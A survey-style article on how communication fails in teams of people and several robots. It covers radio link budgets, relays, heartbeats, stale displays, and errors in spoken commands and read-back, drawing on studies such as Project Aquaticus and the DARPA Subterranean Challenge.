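# Communication failures in mixed human and multi-robot teams: channels, logs and recovering shared understanding

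## Mixed human and robot teams and the ways their communication fails

A mixed human and multi-robot team consists of one or more people working with several autonomous vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground robots) on a shared task. Typical uses are search and rescue, mine inspection and work in damaged nuclear plants. The operator, who directs or supervises the vehicles, may sit in a distant control room or move through the field with them. The vehicles receive orders and send back telemetry, a stream of position, status and sensor data. When this exchange breaks down, the vehicles often continue with their last order or a fallback their designers chose, and the people have to work out afterwards what happened.

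### Who is in the team and what connects them

MIT's *Project Aquaticus*, a testbed in which people and robot boats play capture the flag on a river, is a small example of a mixed team. *Integrating a Multi-Modal Interface in an On-Water Human-Robot Teaming Testbed* (Novitzky, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual side as two people in motorized kayaks and two small autonomous boats. A person gives an order such as "defend the flag", and the boat carries it out unsupervised. An operator on shore can see where every vehicle is and can halt the robot boats with one button.

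Other teams divide the work differently. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) gave one person a ground robot with an arm and another a drone with a radiation sensor, inside a simulated nuclear plant. The drone could find the radiation source but could not turn the valve, so neither operator could finish the task alone. In *MoRoCo*, Tian, Bao and colleagues (2025) model several operators, each with a small fleet, moving through an unmapped site. The operators in that model cannot build maps themselves and know only what the robots bring them about the site.

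A channel is any path by which team members exchange information, and channels run in four directions.

Operators send vehicles orders that range from a single word to continuous steering by joystick. The difference matters when the link is poor. In the scheme of Tian and colleagues, an instruction to avoid some region can be sent whenever the robots and operator next come within range. Driving a robot by hand requires an unbroken chain of relays throughout. A ten-second loss of contact would hardly affect the instruction, but it could wreck a robot under manual control.

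Vehicles send their operators telemetry, video and questions. A robot may request confirmation that it has identified an object correctly, or request help on difficult ground. An outage (a period in which a channel delivers nothing, or nothing in time to be useful) can therefore leave a robot waiting for an answer as well as a person without news.

Robots also exchange maps and messages with one another, and often relay messages for each other. If robot A reaches the operator only through robot B, a fault in the link between the two robots cuts the operator off from A even though the operator's own radio works.

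Finally, people communicate with each other. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, distinguish direct communication, which is talk and gesture, from indirect communication, which passes through a shared display. For example, when one operator drags an object on a tablet, the other operators see it move on theirs. Kenan and colleagues included a condition in which each operator had a separate screen and could not see the partner's. Those pairs had to talk to know what was going on. Without speech they would have no way to communicate, while a pair with a shared display could still use the display.

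Channels that look separate on a diagram may share hardware. In Aquaticus, nearly all communication reaches the kayaker through a headset. One side connects to a handheld radio for referees and safety staff. The other connects to a small computer that handles commands to the robots, conversation with human teammates and spoken announcements about the game. The kayaker uses buttons to choose where their speech goes. If the computer fails, the kayaker loses all three channels at once and has only the handheld radio.

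### Situation awareness and common ground

Situation awareness, an idea from outside robotics, describes part of what communication is supposed to produce. It is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1988, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley distinguished these as three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an operator perceives that a drone's battery is at 20%, comprehends that the drone cannot finish its sweep on that charge, and projects that it will turn for home in four minutes with the eastern corner unsearched.

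It is tempting to assume that more awareness is always better. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, reject this. They interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots and concluded that the awareness a person needs rises and falls during a mission, with the difficulty of the terrain, the danger and the ability of the robots to cope. Trouble starts when actual awareness departs from required awareness, and they name several ways for it to do so:

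- latency, when the operator realizes late that a robot needs help
- loss, when the operator never realizes it
- inaccuracy, when the operator has misread the data
- incompleteness, when the operator has only part of what the task calls for.

Knowing more than the task requires also has a cost, since it tires people out.

Eight of the 16 interviewees connected unreliable or slow links with reduced awareness. One drone operator described awareness of the robot during an interruption as "null and void". When a link only degraded, or one of several channels dropped, interviewees said they still got information, but it came late or in fragments, and decisions became harder. The field has too little direct testimony like this about real communication loss. But the accounts rest on recollection, and 14 of the 16 interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering. The interviews show that practitioners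 recognize the effect but not how large it is.

The other idea is common ground, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold mutually. They call the work of adding to it "grounding". On their account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only after two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps by repeating a number, answering sensibly or simply continuing to pay attention. The pair continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". That threshold rises with the stakes, so a telephone number needs more checking than gossip does.

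A listener, Clark and Brennan add, may be in any of four states with respect to an utterance:

- State 0: did not notice that anyone spoke.
- State 1: noticed speech but did not catch the words.
- State 2: heard the words correctly.
- State 3: understood what the speaker meant.

The difference between the last two is easy to miss. In their example, Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico, who heard every word, asks where.

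Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark and Brennan's idea of common ground from conversation between people to teamwork in general and the design of automation. They argue that common ground is a process of testing, updating and repair rather than something a team simply has. Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home, so he is to follow Alice, but a third person made the arrangement and neither driver has confirmed it with the other. Both cars work and both drivers can see the road, but when Alice turns down several side streets, Bob concludes that she is lost and drops out, and Alice circles back to look for him.

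For practical purposes, an operator and a robot share common ground when the order stored on the vehicle matches the order the operator believes is in force, and the operator reads the vehicle's reports correctly. This test mostly avoids the question of whether a robot can share common ground in the full sense. Either condition can fail. *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2006) reports that a science team exploring through a remote rover made errors both in commanding it and in interpreting the data it returned.

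A model in *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork* (Gao and Cummings, 2014) illustrates why a team needs both situation awareness and common ground. Three operators, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, each control several vehicles, and objects that need attention ("contacts") keep appearing on a map. Each operator holds a belief about every operator's vehicles, including their own. An operator's score for a contact is the distance to it from their nearest suitable vehicle, with busy vehicles counted as infinitely far away. An operator takes the contact if their own score is lower than the scores they attribute to everyone else.

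Suppose Alpha has an idle vehicle 5 km from a new contact, Bravo has an idle one 2 km away, and Charlie's are all busy. If everyone's beliefs are correct, only Bravo goes. If Alpha missed a message and still thinks Bravo is busy, Alpha compares 5 with infinity and goes. Bravo compares 2 with 5 and goes too, so two vehicles do one job. If instead Bravo is busy but Alpha thinks Bravo is idle, Alpha compares 5 with 2 and leaves the contact to Bravo. Bravo's own score is infinite, so nobody goes. In both cases Alpha knows where the contact is and what Alpha's own vehicles are doing, but is wrong about whether Bravo is busy.

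Gao and Cummings observed teams sending duplicate vehicles and leaving contacts waiting while vehicles sat idle. The operators had a working chat window, and Gao and Cummings attribute these failures to people saying too little and overlooking messages that had arrived. Their findings are therefore evidence about attention more than about radio failure, but a missed message has the same effect on how vehicles are assigned, whatever the cause.

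Team members can also understand each other completely and still be wrong. For example, two operators looking at the same out-of-date map may both believe that a corridor is clear and send the robot into rubble.

### Eight kinds of failure

"We lost comms" can describe very different events.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Nothing passes in either direction | A ground robot drives behind thick concrete, and both its video and the operator's commands stop |
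| One-way loss | Messages pass in one direction only | A drone's video still arrives, but the drone no longer receives orders, including the order to stop |
| Delay | Messages arrive, but late | Operators whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed responded late to a person's signals because the robot's video lagged |
| Intermittent delivery | Contact comes and goes | In the teams that Tian and colleagues model, a robot's map reaches the operator only when robots meet and pass it along |
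| Corruption | The content changes on the way | Interference alters one digit of a destination, and the vehicle heads for the wrong building |
| Command misheard | The receiver gets the wrong words | Speech software takes "Red Three" for "Red Four", and the wrong boat goes to defend |
| Command misunderstood | The receiver gets the right words and the wrong meaning | The operator wants a boat to block the approach to the flag, and the "defend" program makes it circle the flag |
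| Old data shown as current | A display gives no sign of the data's age | A vehicle's icon stays at its last reported position for ten minutes and looks like every other icon |

Types of communication failure overlap in practice. After a total loss of communication, the display shows old data within seconds, and nothing marks it as old unless the designer has provided for that. Intermittent delivery may not count as a failure. Tian and colleagues plan for it by having the robots schedule their meetings so that news reaches the operator within a set time. It becomes a failure when the task needs a steadier connection, for example to carry live video.

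It may be better to rank these failures by how likely anyone is to notice them. People notice a frozen video picture fairly soon, but a misunderstood command goes unnoticed because every message arrived and every status light is green. When people talk to each other, the next turn of the conversation usually exposes the error, as Chico's question does. An operator has no such chance to catch it when a vehicle returns only an acknowledgement, which confirms that the message arrived. The spoken-command system in Aquaticus asks the speaker to confirm the words it recognized and then replies "Command Sent". This is evidence that the system recognized the words correctly and sent the command, but it doesn't show what the boat will do.

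Klein and colleagues point out that teammates with a shared routine can draw conclusions from inaction. For example, if a trained colleague would have reported a fire, no report means no fire. This is efficient, and good teams rely on it. But during an outage that nobody has noticed, the inference is unreliable because the team can't tell whether a silent teammate has nothing to report or is unable to report.

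### Why restoring the link does not restore understanding

The vehicles and the world keep changing while the channel is down. For example, an operator sends a boat to search the north bank and then loses contact for four minutes. The boat finishes the search, detects something and turns south to follow it, while a second operator promises the north bank to somebody else. When the link returns, the first message gives the boat's position, speed and battery level accurately, but not the reason it is heading south. The operator might reasonably take the new course for a fault and order the boat back.

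People can misread what a robot is doing even when there is no outage. One person interviewed by Senaratne and colleagues, who worked beside a manufacturing robot, thought it was broken because it was not moving, when it was in fact planning. The person intervened and disrupted the job. An operator returning after an outage could make this mistake at least as easily, since they have less context to prevent it.

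Even with a well-designed delivery guarantee, an operator's knowledge can lag behind the robots'. Tian and colleagues require that everything the robots have mapped by time *t* must be in the operator's map by time *t* + *T*, where *T* is a limit the operator sets. If *T* is five minutes, then at 12:05 the operator's map must contain everything the robots had mapped by 12:00, but it need not contain anything they have mapped since. The condition also covers only the arrival of data, so an operator who was busy with another robot at 12:05 may not look at the new part of the map until 12:10.

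It helps, then, to treat a communication failure as up to three separate losses, each with its own remedy.

The channel is the path that messages travel along. Teams repair it by technical means, such as moving a vehicle, adding a relay, switching to another radio or waiting. Some of the search-and-rescue operators in the interviews had their robots drop WiFi nodes along the route to act as relays.

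The record is the account of what happened and when, including which orders were in force. Restoring a channel does not recover it unless some vehicle or computer stored the events in the meantime. The record can also disappear while every channel works. The tablet interface of Patel and colleagues has a text log of other operators' actions that keeps only the last three. That is presumably enough for somebody watching continuously, but an operator who looks away for four actions cannot find the first of them in the log.

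The picture is what the operator has in mind, and only the operator's own attention can repair it. Another interviewee of Senaratne and colleagues sent a robot back to a door that had been open earlier and found it closed. The operator had relied on memory even though the robot's sensor data was available. The picture should also be able to stay accurate for a while after the channel fails. Someone who knows a vehicle's route and its fallback behavior can probably predict its position tolerably well for the first minute or two of an outage. The channel can fail in an instant, but how quickly the picture goes out of date depends on how predictable the vehicle is.

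Klein and colleagues support the split between record and picture when they divide common ground into what people bring with them, the "public events so far" and the current state of the activity. In their opening example, a senior anesthesiologist leaves the operating theatre during a quiet phase of surgery, the patient's heart rate falls too low, and the resident's treatment temporarily pushes it too high. The senior doctor returns, reads the monitors and remarks on the fast pulse, and the resident answers that it is better than a slow one. The monitors were accurate and the senior doctor had read them correctly, but didn't know that the fast pulse had followed a slow one. The resident could explain this in one short sentence because they had stayed in the room. After an outage that cut off every person on the team, there may be no such colleague, and the explanation has to come from whatever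 the vehicles stored.

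## How radio links fail and how the loss is noticed

A vehicle's status report passes through a transmitter, air or rock, sometimes several relays, a software queue and a display before the operator can use it, and it can fail at any of these points. Engineers have measured such failures on real robots fairly often, but have less often measured what the operator noticed.

### The link budget

Engineers use a link budget to judge whether a radio link will hold. They subtract the losses along the way from the transmitted power and compare the result with the weakest signal the receiver can use. They measure losses in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, and power in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. So 20 dBm is 100 milliwatts, and -90 dBm is a billionth of a milliwatt.

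A signal weakens with distance even when nothing is in the way. The standard formula appears in ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), a recommendation from the UN's telecommunication agency, which rounds the constant to 32.4:

loss in dB = 20 log10(distance in km) + 20 log10(frequency in MHz) + 32.44

At 2,400 MHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, free-space loss is about 80 dB at 100 m and 100 dB at 1 km. Suppose a vehicle transmits at 20 dBm, the antennas add no gain and the receiver needs at least -90 dBm. At 1 km the receiver gets -80 dBm, a margin of 10 dB. A wall that adds 15 dB of loss breaks the link, and the vehicle has to come within about 560 m to restore it. At 100 m the margin is 30 dB, so the link still works through the same wall.

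The formula fits some sites better than others. In 2004 Ulam and Arkin, in *When Good Comms Go Bad*, found that the free-space model matched real robots' radios at a US Army urban training site better than two alternatives did. For robots exploring underground, Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *ACHORD*, fitted a much steeper curve: 34 dB of loss at one meter and another 38.3 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, compared with 20 dB in free space. The radio in the example can tolerate 110 dB of loss, which gives it a range of about 3 km in free space but less than 100 m on the steeper curve. The comparison is rough because the curve comes from different radios.

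### Open ground, buildings, rock and water

Xu, Mankai and Alouini (2026), in *Wi-Fi HaLow (IEEE 802.11ah) for Long-Range Monitoring Links*, tested small radios for HaLow, a kind of Wi-Fi that uses frequencies below 1 GHz to reach farther. With a clear view, the link still worked at 814 m, but its speed fell from 9.45 megabits per second (Mbps) at 104 m to 0.15 Mbps at 814 m. An operator could take this slowdown over hundreds of meters as a warning. Among obstacles, the link still carried between 1.5 and 6.1 Mbps at 63 m, depending on the channel width, but failed at around 120 m, even with narrower channels.

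A radio link can fail just as abruptly when a robot turns a corner. In *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration*, Achey, Crockett and colleagues (2026) measured the signal between two robots in a narrow corridor. It stayed strong for 40 m, then dropped rapidly and disappeared after the leading robot turned into a side hallway.

Radio range also depends on equipment. In *REALMS2*, van der Meer, Chovet and colleagues (2025) kept contact with a rover out to about 220 m in open view. In *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments*, Lajoie, Soma and colleagues (2026) tended to lose contact beyond about 40 m on a simulated Martian landscape. They had kept the routers' standard antennas to make the test harder, and expected better ones to cover the whole site. A range measured by one team is therefore a poor basis for planning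 another team's mission.

As a radio link weakens, it fails for large messages long before small ones. At 220 m, van der Meer and colleagues could still send driving commands but could not get usable pictures back. HaLow managed 0.15 Mbps at 814 m. At that rate, a 1-kilobyte status message takes about a twentieth of a second, a 100-kilobyte photograph about 5 seconds and a 10-megabyte laser scan about 9 minutes. These sizes are estimates by Achey and colleagues for typical robot data. The same link can therefore work for telemetry but be effectively down for anyone who needs the scan.

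Lower frequencies usually get through walls better. During a mock nuclear inspection, Vannini, Dubois and colleagues (2025, *ASAP-MO*) had trouble reaching a robot inside a building over their 5 GHz network. They switched to 915 MHz radios and could then drive it from the base station, but with less bandwidth, so they sent a view of the robot's screen instead of its raw camera and laser data. Since they changed the make of radio along with the frequency, frequency alone may not explain the improvement. Soldiers and defense officials who watched the demonstration described another solution, robots that trail up to 150 m of optical fiber.

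Rock is even harder for radio signals to penetrate, though long waves get through better than short ones. *Subsurface Propagation Characteristics of Medium-Wave Electromagnetic Fields* (2026) reports that FM broadcasts, with wavelengths of about 3 m, weakened sharply in the rock entrance to a quarry. A medium-wave broadcast, with a wavelength of hundreds of meters, reached deep inside. A power line into the quarry re-radiated some of the signal, and that part disappeared when the researchers switched off the breaker. Medium wave has far too little capacity for video and could carry short messages at best.

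Radio hardly works under water. Sea water absorbs Wi-Fi frequencies within centimeters, so submerged vehicles mostly communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 m per second, so a command takes about a second to reach a vehicle 1.5 km away, and the reply takes another. Radio in air covers that distance in 5 microseconds. Acoustic links also tend to carry kilobits per second rather than megabits, and echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal.

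### Relays and dropped radios

A relay replaces one long or blocked path with shorter, clearer ones. When van der Meer and colleagues parked a second rover between the operator and the rover at 220 m, bandwidth rose by a factor of 2 to 10 and pictures came through. Xu and colleagues reached 901 m with two fixed relays and 1,110 m with three. The gain in distance is modest, but the relayed link at 901 m was nearly five times as fast as the direct link at 814 m. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that a network of about four relay radios improved contact with a walking robot in forests. The robot's built-in Wi-Fi had been too weak for the operator to follow its mission.

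Teams tested radio relays on a large scale in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. DARPA, a US defense research agency, had them send robots into tunnels, underground urban sites and caves to find objects and report them to a base station, with one human supervisor per team. Many robots dropped small radios along the route to serve as relays.

*CERBERUS* (2022) reports that a radio dropped by a robot in a straight tunnel could communicate reliably over about 100 m. Choosing where to drop a radio was difficult because a few centimeters can greatly change the power received, and a nearby radio may have a worse signal than a distant one. The team left the choice to its human supervisor. Its robots still dropped radios on human command when the team won the competition, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

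Saboia and colleagues, from a rival team, automated the decision to drop a radio. Each robot monitored the links on its route to the base and rated the route by its weakest link. When that rating fell below a threshold, the robot dropped a radio, backtracking first if necessary. In a 60-minute test in a limestone mine, six robots placed 13 radios and kept contact out to 173 m, but no robot was in contact for more than 16 minutes. In an hour-long run on a more compact course, on the last day of the competition, seven radios gave up to 47 minutes of contact. Some of the time out of contact was intentional, because the robots were meant to explore beyond the network.

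Each added relay makes a message more likely to be lost. If each of three hops independently delivers 95% of messages, the chain delivers only 86%. The hops also usually share the same radio capacity. Routes break as robots move, and the software needs time to find new ones. Biggie and McGuire (2022), in *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments*, found that one widely used routing program took about 10 seconds to reconnect, while the one they chose took about 1 second. Only the faster program would let a robot report home if it had a connection for just three seconds while passing a gap in the rock.

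Robots can also carry data. An Australian team first used a long chain of dropped radios, but *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that the team's robots dropped only a few, and relayed most data or carried it back. The team then concentrated on robots that could work out of radio range. One of Saboia and colleagues' robots got stuck out of radio contact, and they recovered its data only because another robot came close enough to pass it on.

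A robot may need the network to plan as well as to receive orders. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) used a ground robot that relied on a language model, accessed over the network, for planning. One of three attempts at a 1.2 km mission failed because the robot lost contact and could no longer plan.

### Interference, jamming and congestion

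A signal also has to be clearly stronger than the background noise. Achey and colleagues take -88 dBm as a typical noise level and treat signals near or below it as unreliable. In the worked example, the received signal is -80 dBm at 1 km. If another transmitter raises the noise by 10 dB, the link may fail even though the vehicle has not moved. Vannini and colleagues had this kind of interference from other Wi-Fi networks in the building.

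Jamming is deliberate interference. It works by adding noise at the receiver, so a jammer close to a vehicle can block the operator's commands while the vehicle's telemetry still gets through. The operator then sees a vehicle that appears to be working normally but doesn't respond to commands.

A team can also overload its own network. In *NeuroMesh* (2026), with three robots only 1 to 7 m apart, small control messages took 4.8 milliseconds on average with 0.3% of packets lost, while large blocks of sensor data took 2.7 seconds with 10.9% lost. More vehicles mean more traffic, but this can add little delay if the messages are small. In *Sharing the Load* (2025), the average delay rose from about 34 milliseconds in a convoy of two rovers to between 46 and 58 in a convoy of four.

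Bulky data can delay urgent data. In early tests by Biggie and McGuire, robots sent complete maps, which filled the channel and held up telemetry and reports of found objects. They changed the software to send only new pieces of map and to put urgent messages first. But each robot ranked only its own messages, so one robot's video could still delay another's telemetry.

### What retries can do

Senders usually handle a lost message by resending it until an acknowledgement comes back. If each transmission has an independent 30% chance of being lost, three tries all fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Allowing up to three tries therefore delivers 97.3% of messages and increases traffic by about 39%.

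A loss percentage is of little use without some idea of how the losses cluster. If a robot is behind a concrete pillar for ten seconds, three tries within one second all fail for the same reason. Two links might each lose 30% of messages over ten minutes, one at random and the other because it works perfectly for seven minutes and then goes dead for three. Three quick tries deliver 97.3% of messages on the first link but barely more than 70% on the second, where the sender would do better to keep the message and try again later.

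Even a small rate of random packet loss can stop most large messages from arriving, because software splits each message into packets and all of them have to get through. Lee, Kim and colleagues measured this in *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (2025), using ROS 2, the most popular open-source software for connecting the parts of a robot system. With 1% of packets lost and no retries, 77% of 33-kilobyte messages arrived but only 9% of 330-kilobyte ones. These results are close to the calculated rates, which are 80% for the small message (about 22 packets, so 0.99 to the power 22) and 11% for the large one (about 220 packets).

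### Old data when the link returns

A sender that stores messages during an outage can overload the link when it returns. Lee and colleagues cut a Wi-Fi link for 10 seconds while one computer was sending another 30 messages a second, each of 231 kilobytes. The sending software could not detect the outage and, with its default limit of 400 stored messages, built up a backlog of about 300, or 69 megabytes. It sent them all at once when the link came back. The burst overloaded the channel and caused losses, which led to more retries, so delivery fell to as low as 5 messages a second and stayed low for a long time. When the limit was 10 stored messages, delivery soon returned to 30 a second.

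When contact returns, the robot sends its backlog oldest first, so the operator may be seeing old data while the robot's current status is still in the queue.

Lee and colleagues recommend storing no more than the link can carry in about a second, which in their example is roughly 130 messages of that size. Discarding everything older is fine for video but not for a report that a robot has found a casualty, so the two need different treatment. Saboia and colleagues separated their data into three types: urgent data, such as the positions of robots about to collide; telemetry and maps, which must arrive in order; and reports of found objects, which must arrive but can do so in any order. Their queues grew much less after they stopped requiring the reports to arrive in order. However, the comparison is between two competition days with different numbers of robots and relays, so the new rule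 may not account for all of the improvement.

### Detecting the loss with a heartbeat

A heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals, makes silence informative, because a missing beat means that something has gone wrong. The designer has to decide how many missed beats should raise the alarm. With one beat a second and 30% random loss, the choices look like this:

| Missed beats before alarm | Chance that a given run of beats is all missed | False alarms per hour | Time from last beat received to alarm |
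|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 756 | 1 s |
| 3 | 2.7% | 68 | 3 s |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6 | 5 s |
| 8 | 0.007% | about 1 every 6 hours | 8 s |

A 2.7% chance of missing three beats in a row causes frequent false alarms because there are 3,600 beats in an hour. A false alarm begins whenever one beat arrives and the next three do not, which happens at 0.7 × 2.7%, or 1.9%, of beats. That is about 68 false alarms an hour, and few operators would keep paying attention to an alarm that went off that often. Raising the threshold by one beat makes false alarms rarer but delays the true alarm by a second. With a threshold of eight beats, a vehicle moving at 2 m per second can travel 16 m before anyone knows it is out of contact.

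The right number of missed heartbeats to wait for before raising an alarm depends on how the link normally behaves. With one heartbeat per second and 1% random loss, an alarm set to three misses in a row goes off falsely about once in 280 hours, so waiting for eight is unnecessary. Brief real interruptions can also set off the alarm, and Ulam and Arkin had their detector ignore them so that robots did not treat each one as a complete failure. Late heartbeats need some allowance too, but perhaps not much. For one robot in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, Biggie and McGuire found that most messages due every second arrived within 5% of the expected time, even over several relays.

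More frequent heartbeats would reveal a lost link sooner but add traffic. Biggie and McGuire warn that this traffic grows quickly in a large mesh, where every radio repeats every broadcast. Their software also used the heartbeat to limit backlogs. Once a robot had been silent long enough, the others discarded messages for it instead of storing them.

A steady heartbeat from the vehicle shows only that the vehicle can reach the operator, not that the operator can reach the vehicle. To check both directions, the vehicle can include in each beat the number of the last beat it received from the operator. A heartbeat is also so small that it may keep arriving over a link that has become too weak for pictures.

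### Frozen displays and the age of data

Frozen video is easy to spot if the scene was moving, but a camera pointed down an empty corridor gives the same picture whether it is live or ten minutes old. An icon that has stopped moving could mean that the vehicle has stopped. After the link fails, the battery reading holds steady and no new warnings appear. A calm mission looks the same, so an operator with several vehicles has good reason to look at a busier one.

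Showing the age of each item removes much of the ambiguity. "Battery 62%, 2 seconds ago" and "Battery 62%, 9 minutes ago" call for different reactions. Age also helps operators work out how far a robot could have moved. If its top speed is 1 m per second and its reported position is 40 seconds old, it must be within 40 m of its icon. On one day of the Subterranean Challenge final, one of Saboia and colleagues' robots could not deliver data for 1,058 seconds, or over 17 minutes. Assuming the same top speed, it could have been about a kilometer from its last reported position by the end of that gap. What counts as old depends on the item, since five seconds without telemetry may be a fault, while five seconds without a new map usually is not.

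The age of data should run from event time, when the vehicle took the measurement, not from receipt time, when the message reached the operator. A counter that restarts with every arrival shows zero after an outage, even while the backlog delivers pictures that are ten seconds old. Counting from event time requires clocks that agree, and Lajoie and colleagues used their ground station to synchronize the robots' clocks. If a vehicle's clock is 30 seconds behind, fresh data looks 30 seconds old and worries the operator needlessly. A clock that is 30 seconds ahead is more dangerous, because data that is 30 seconds old looks new.

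## How spoken commands and spoken reports fail

A spoken order can fail even when the radio delivers all of it. The speaker has to find the right words, software has to turn the sound into an order, and the speaker has to hear the reply. Project Aquaticus, the capture-the-flag testbed with kayaks and robot boats, is a useful example because its developers documented most of these steps. They made sound the main channel to imitate fighter pilots talking to each other over radios (Novitzky, Robinette and colleagues, 2019, *Aquaticus*).

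### One order from button to boat

Suppose a kayaker on the red team wants the robot boat Red Three to guard the flag. According to MIT's briefing for participants, the kayaker holds down a button marked "Robo", waits for a ding, says "Red Three, Defend" and lets go. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and a second program, the dialogue manager, plays the question "Did you mean, Red Three, Defend?" If the kayaker says yes, the dialogue manager sends the order, a synthetic voice announces "Command Sent", and the boat switches to its defending behavior. If the kayaker says no, the dialogue manager cancels the order.

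The kayaker can press the "Team" button by mistake and send the order to human teammates instead of the boat. Both buttons respond with a ding, so the only sign of the mistake is that no "Did you mean" follows. A kayaker who starts talking before the ding may lose the beginning of the order, which is the boat's name.

The kayaker can also forget the wording, which matters because the recognizer accepts only sentences that fit a fixed grammar. In the example in the software's manual, *uSpeechRec* (Novitzky, 2019), a sentence is either a name followed by a command or a plain yes or no. With four names and four commands, that makes 18 permitted sentences, including "Arnold, follow" but not "Arnold, come with me". MIT gave participants a cheat sheet, but *Wait, I'm tagged?!* (Franck, Chewar and colleagues, 2020) reports that many operators still had trouble remembering the keywords and their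 order.

Noise is another problem. MIT had participants practice their commands on the dock and again while driving at full speed, presumably because the engine, wind and water change what the microphone picks up.

Novitzky warns that the recognizer can also choose the wrong sentence, because it only outputs the most likely one in its grammar. The software therefore gives each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the dialogue manager can reject a sentence with a low score. In the manual's sample output, the words of "Blue Three Attack" score 1.00, 0.91 and 0.74, while a "No" scores only 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the attack order and reject the "No". A kayaker says "No" at the confirmation step to stop a misrecognized order, so the correction depends on the same microphone and recognizer that made the error.

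Finally, if the kayaker does not hear the reply, they cannot tell whether the order went out. Repeating "defend" does no harm, but repeating an order such as "move 20 meters forward" could. Even if the kayaker hears "Command Sent", the link may be lost, because the dialogue manager appears to run on the kayak's own computer.

### Following a game by ear

In the summer of 2018, Novitzky and colleagues recorded 13 games, from one against one to four against four. Each player's headset played a bell when the player entered a flag zone, a buzzer when they left it, and a synthetic voice announcing events such as "Blue One has the red flag." It had no sound to indicate that an opponent was close enough to tag.

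In questionnaires and interviews afterward, participants said they found it very difficult to keep situation awareness from sound alone. Their main complaint was losing track of the state of the game. Franck and colleagues report that some players had missed that they were out of play, so they kept trying to tag opponents or grab the flag and could not understand why they were refused.

This evidence comes from players' comments. Nobody played the same game with a visual display, so the trials cannot separate the effect of sound from the effect of steering a kayak through an unfamiliar game. Novitzky and colleagues planned to compare sound with an icon display in the cockpit.

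Still, there is good reason to believe the players. An announcement lasts only two or three seconds, and speech lacks "reviewability", which Clark and Brennan list among the properties of a medium and which lets a reader go back to a letter. A kayaker who was talking, steering around a buoy or listening to a referee in the other ear cannot check afterward what was said. Even a kayaker who heard the announcement has to remember it until it matters, along with similar announcements about as many as seven other vehicles.

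The kayaker could instead ask, and Novitzky's manual shows how to add a "status" command for this. But asking requires going through the button, the ding and the confirmation, and people ask only when they suspect they have missed something.

### An order that arrived and still failed

Franck and colleagues describe a failure from earlier trials in which this missing knowledge disabled a robot. An opponent tags a robot boat. A tagged boat cannot tag anyone until it has returned to its home flag zone, so the robot heads there without needing an order. On the way, its operator says "defend". The robot drops the trip home, takes up its defending pattern and circles its own flag. It asks the game computer for permission to tag each opponent who comes near, and the computer refuses every time because the robot is still tagged. (The circle presumably runs outside the zone where tags clear.)

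The robot received the full "defend" order and carried it out correctly, but the operator did not know that the robot was tagged. The operator may have been busy when the tag was announced, or may have forgotten the announcement. From the kayak, a tagged boat circling its flag looks the same as a healthy defender, so the operator has no reason to check and may leave the flag to a boat that cannot protect it.

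Franck and colleagues did not count how often this happened. They proposed to measure the problem by putting an operator into a simulated game where the robot is already circling and timing how long the operator takes to notice. They hoped an augmented-reality overlay would shorten that time.

The confirmation question, "Did you mean, Blue Three, Defend?", could not have prevented the failure because it checks only the words, which were right. Checking the order against the boat's condition might have worked. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a command scheme for drone teams that compares each order with what the vehicle can do in its current condition. A drone on the ground cannot land, so the software rejects an order to land and notifies the operator. Under the same rule, the software would reject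 an order for a tagged boat to defend, or have the boat finish clearing its tag first. But the designers would have to anticipate each such conflict, and in Aquaticus the boat was physically able to carry out the order.

### What read-back catches

In read-back, the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can correct any wrong words before anyone acts on them. A "Did you mean" prompt is an automated version. The most useful measurements of read-back come from air traffic control, where pilots repeat radio instructions and controllers listen for mistakes.

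*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours of tape from eight busy US facilities. Among 9,409 clearances (instructions such as a new heading or altitude), there were 81 incorrect read-backs, in which the pilot repeated the instruction wrongly. That is just under 1%. Controllers failed to correct 32 of these errors, or about one for every 300 clearances and two for every three hours of tape.

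The true number of misheard clearances was probably higher, because the tape holds no sign of an error if the pilot did not repeat the misheard part. Pilots read back the full message only 60% of the time. They repeated part of it in another 26% of cases and gave only an acknowledgment such as "roger" in 5%.

Controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that wrong altitudes are easier to catch because a controller routinely assigns the same ones. Controllers can also miss an error when they hear the numbers they expect. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot swapped the two, reading back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller did not correct the error.

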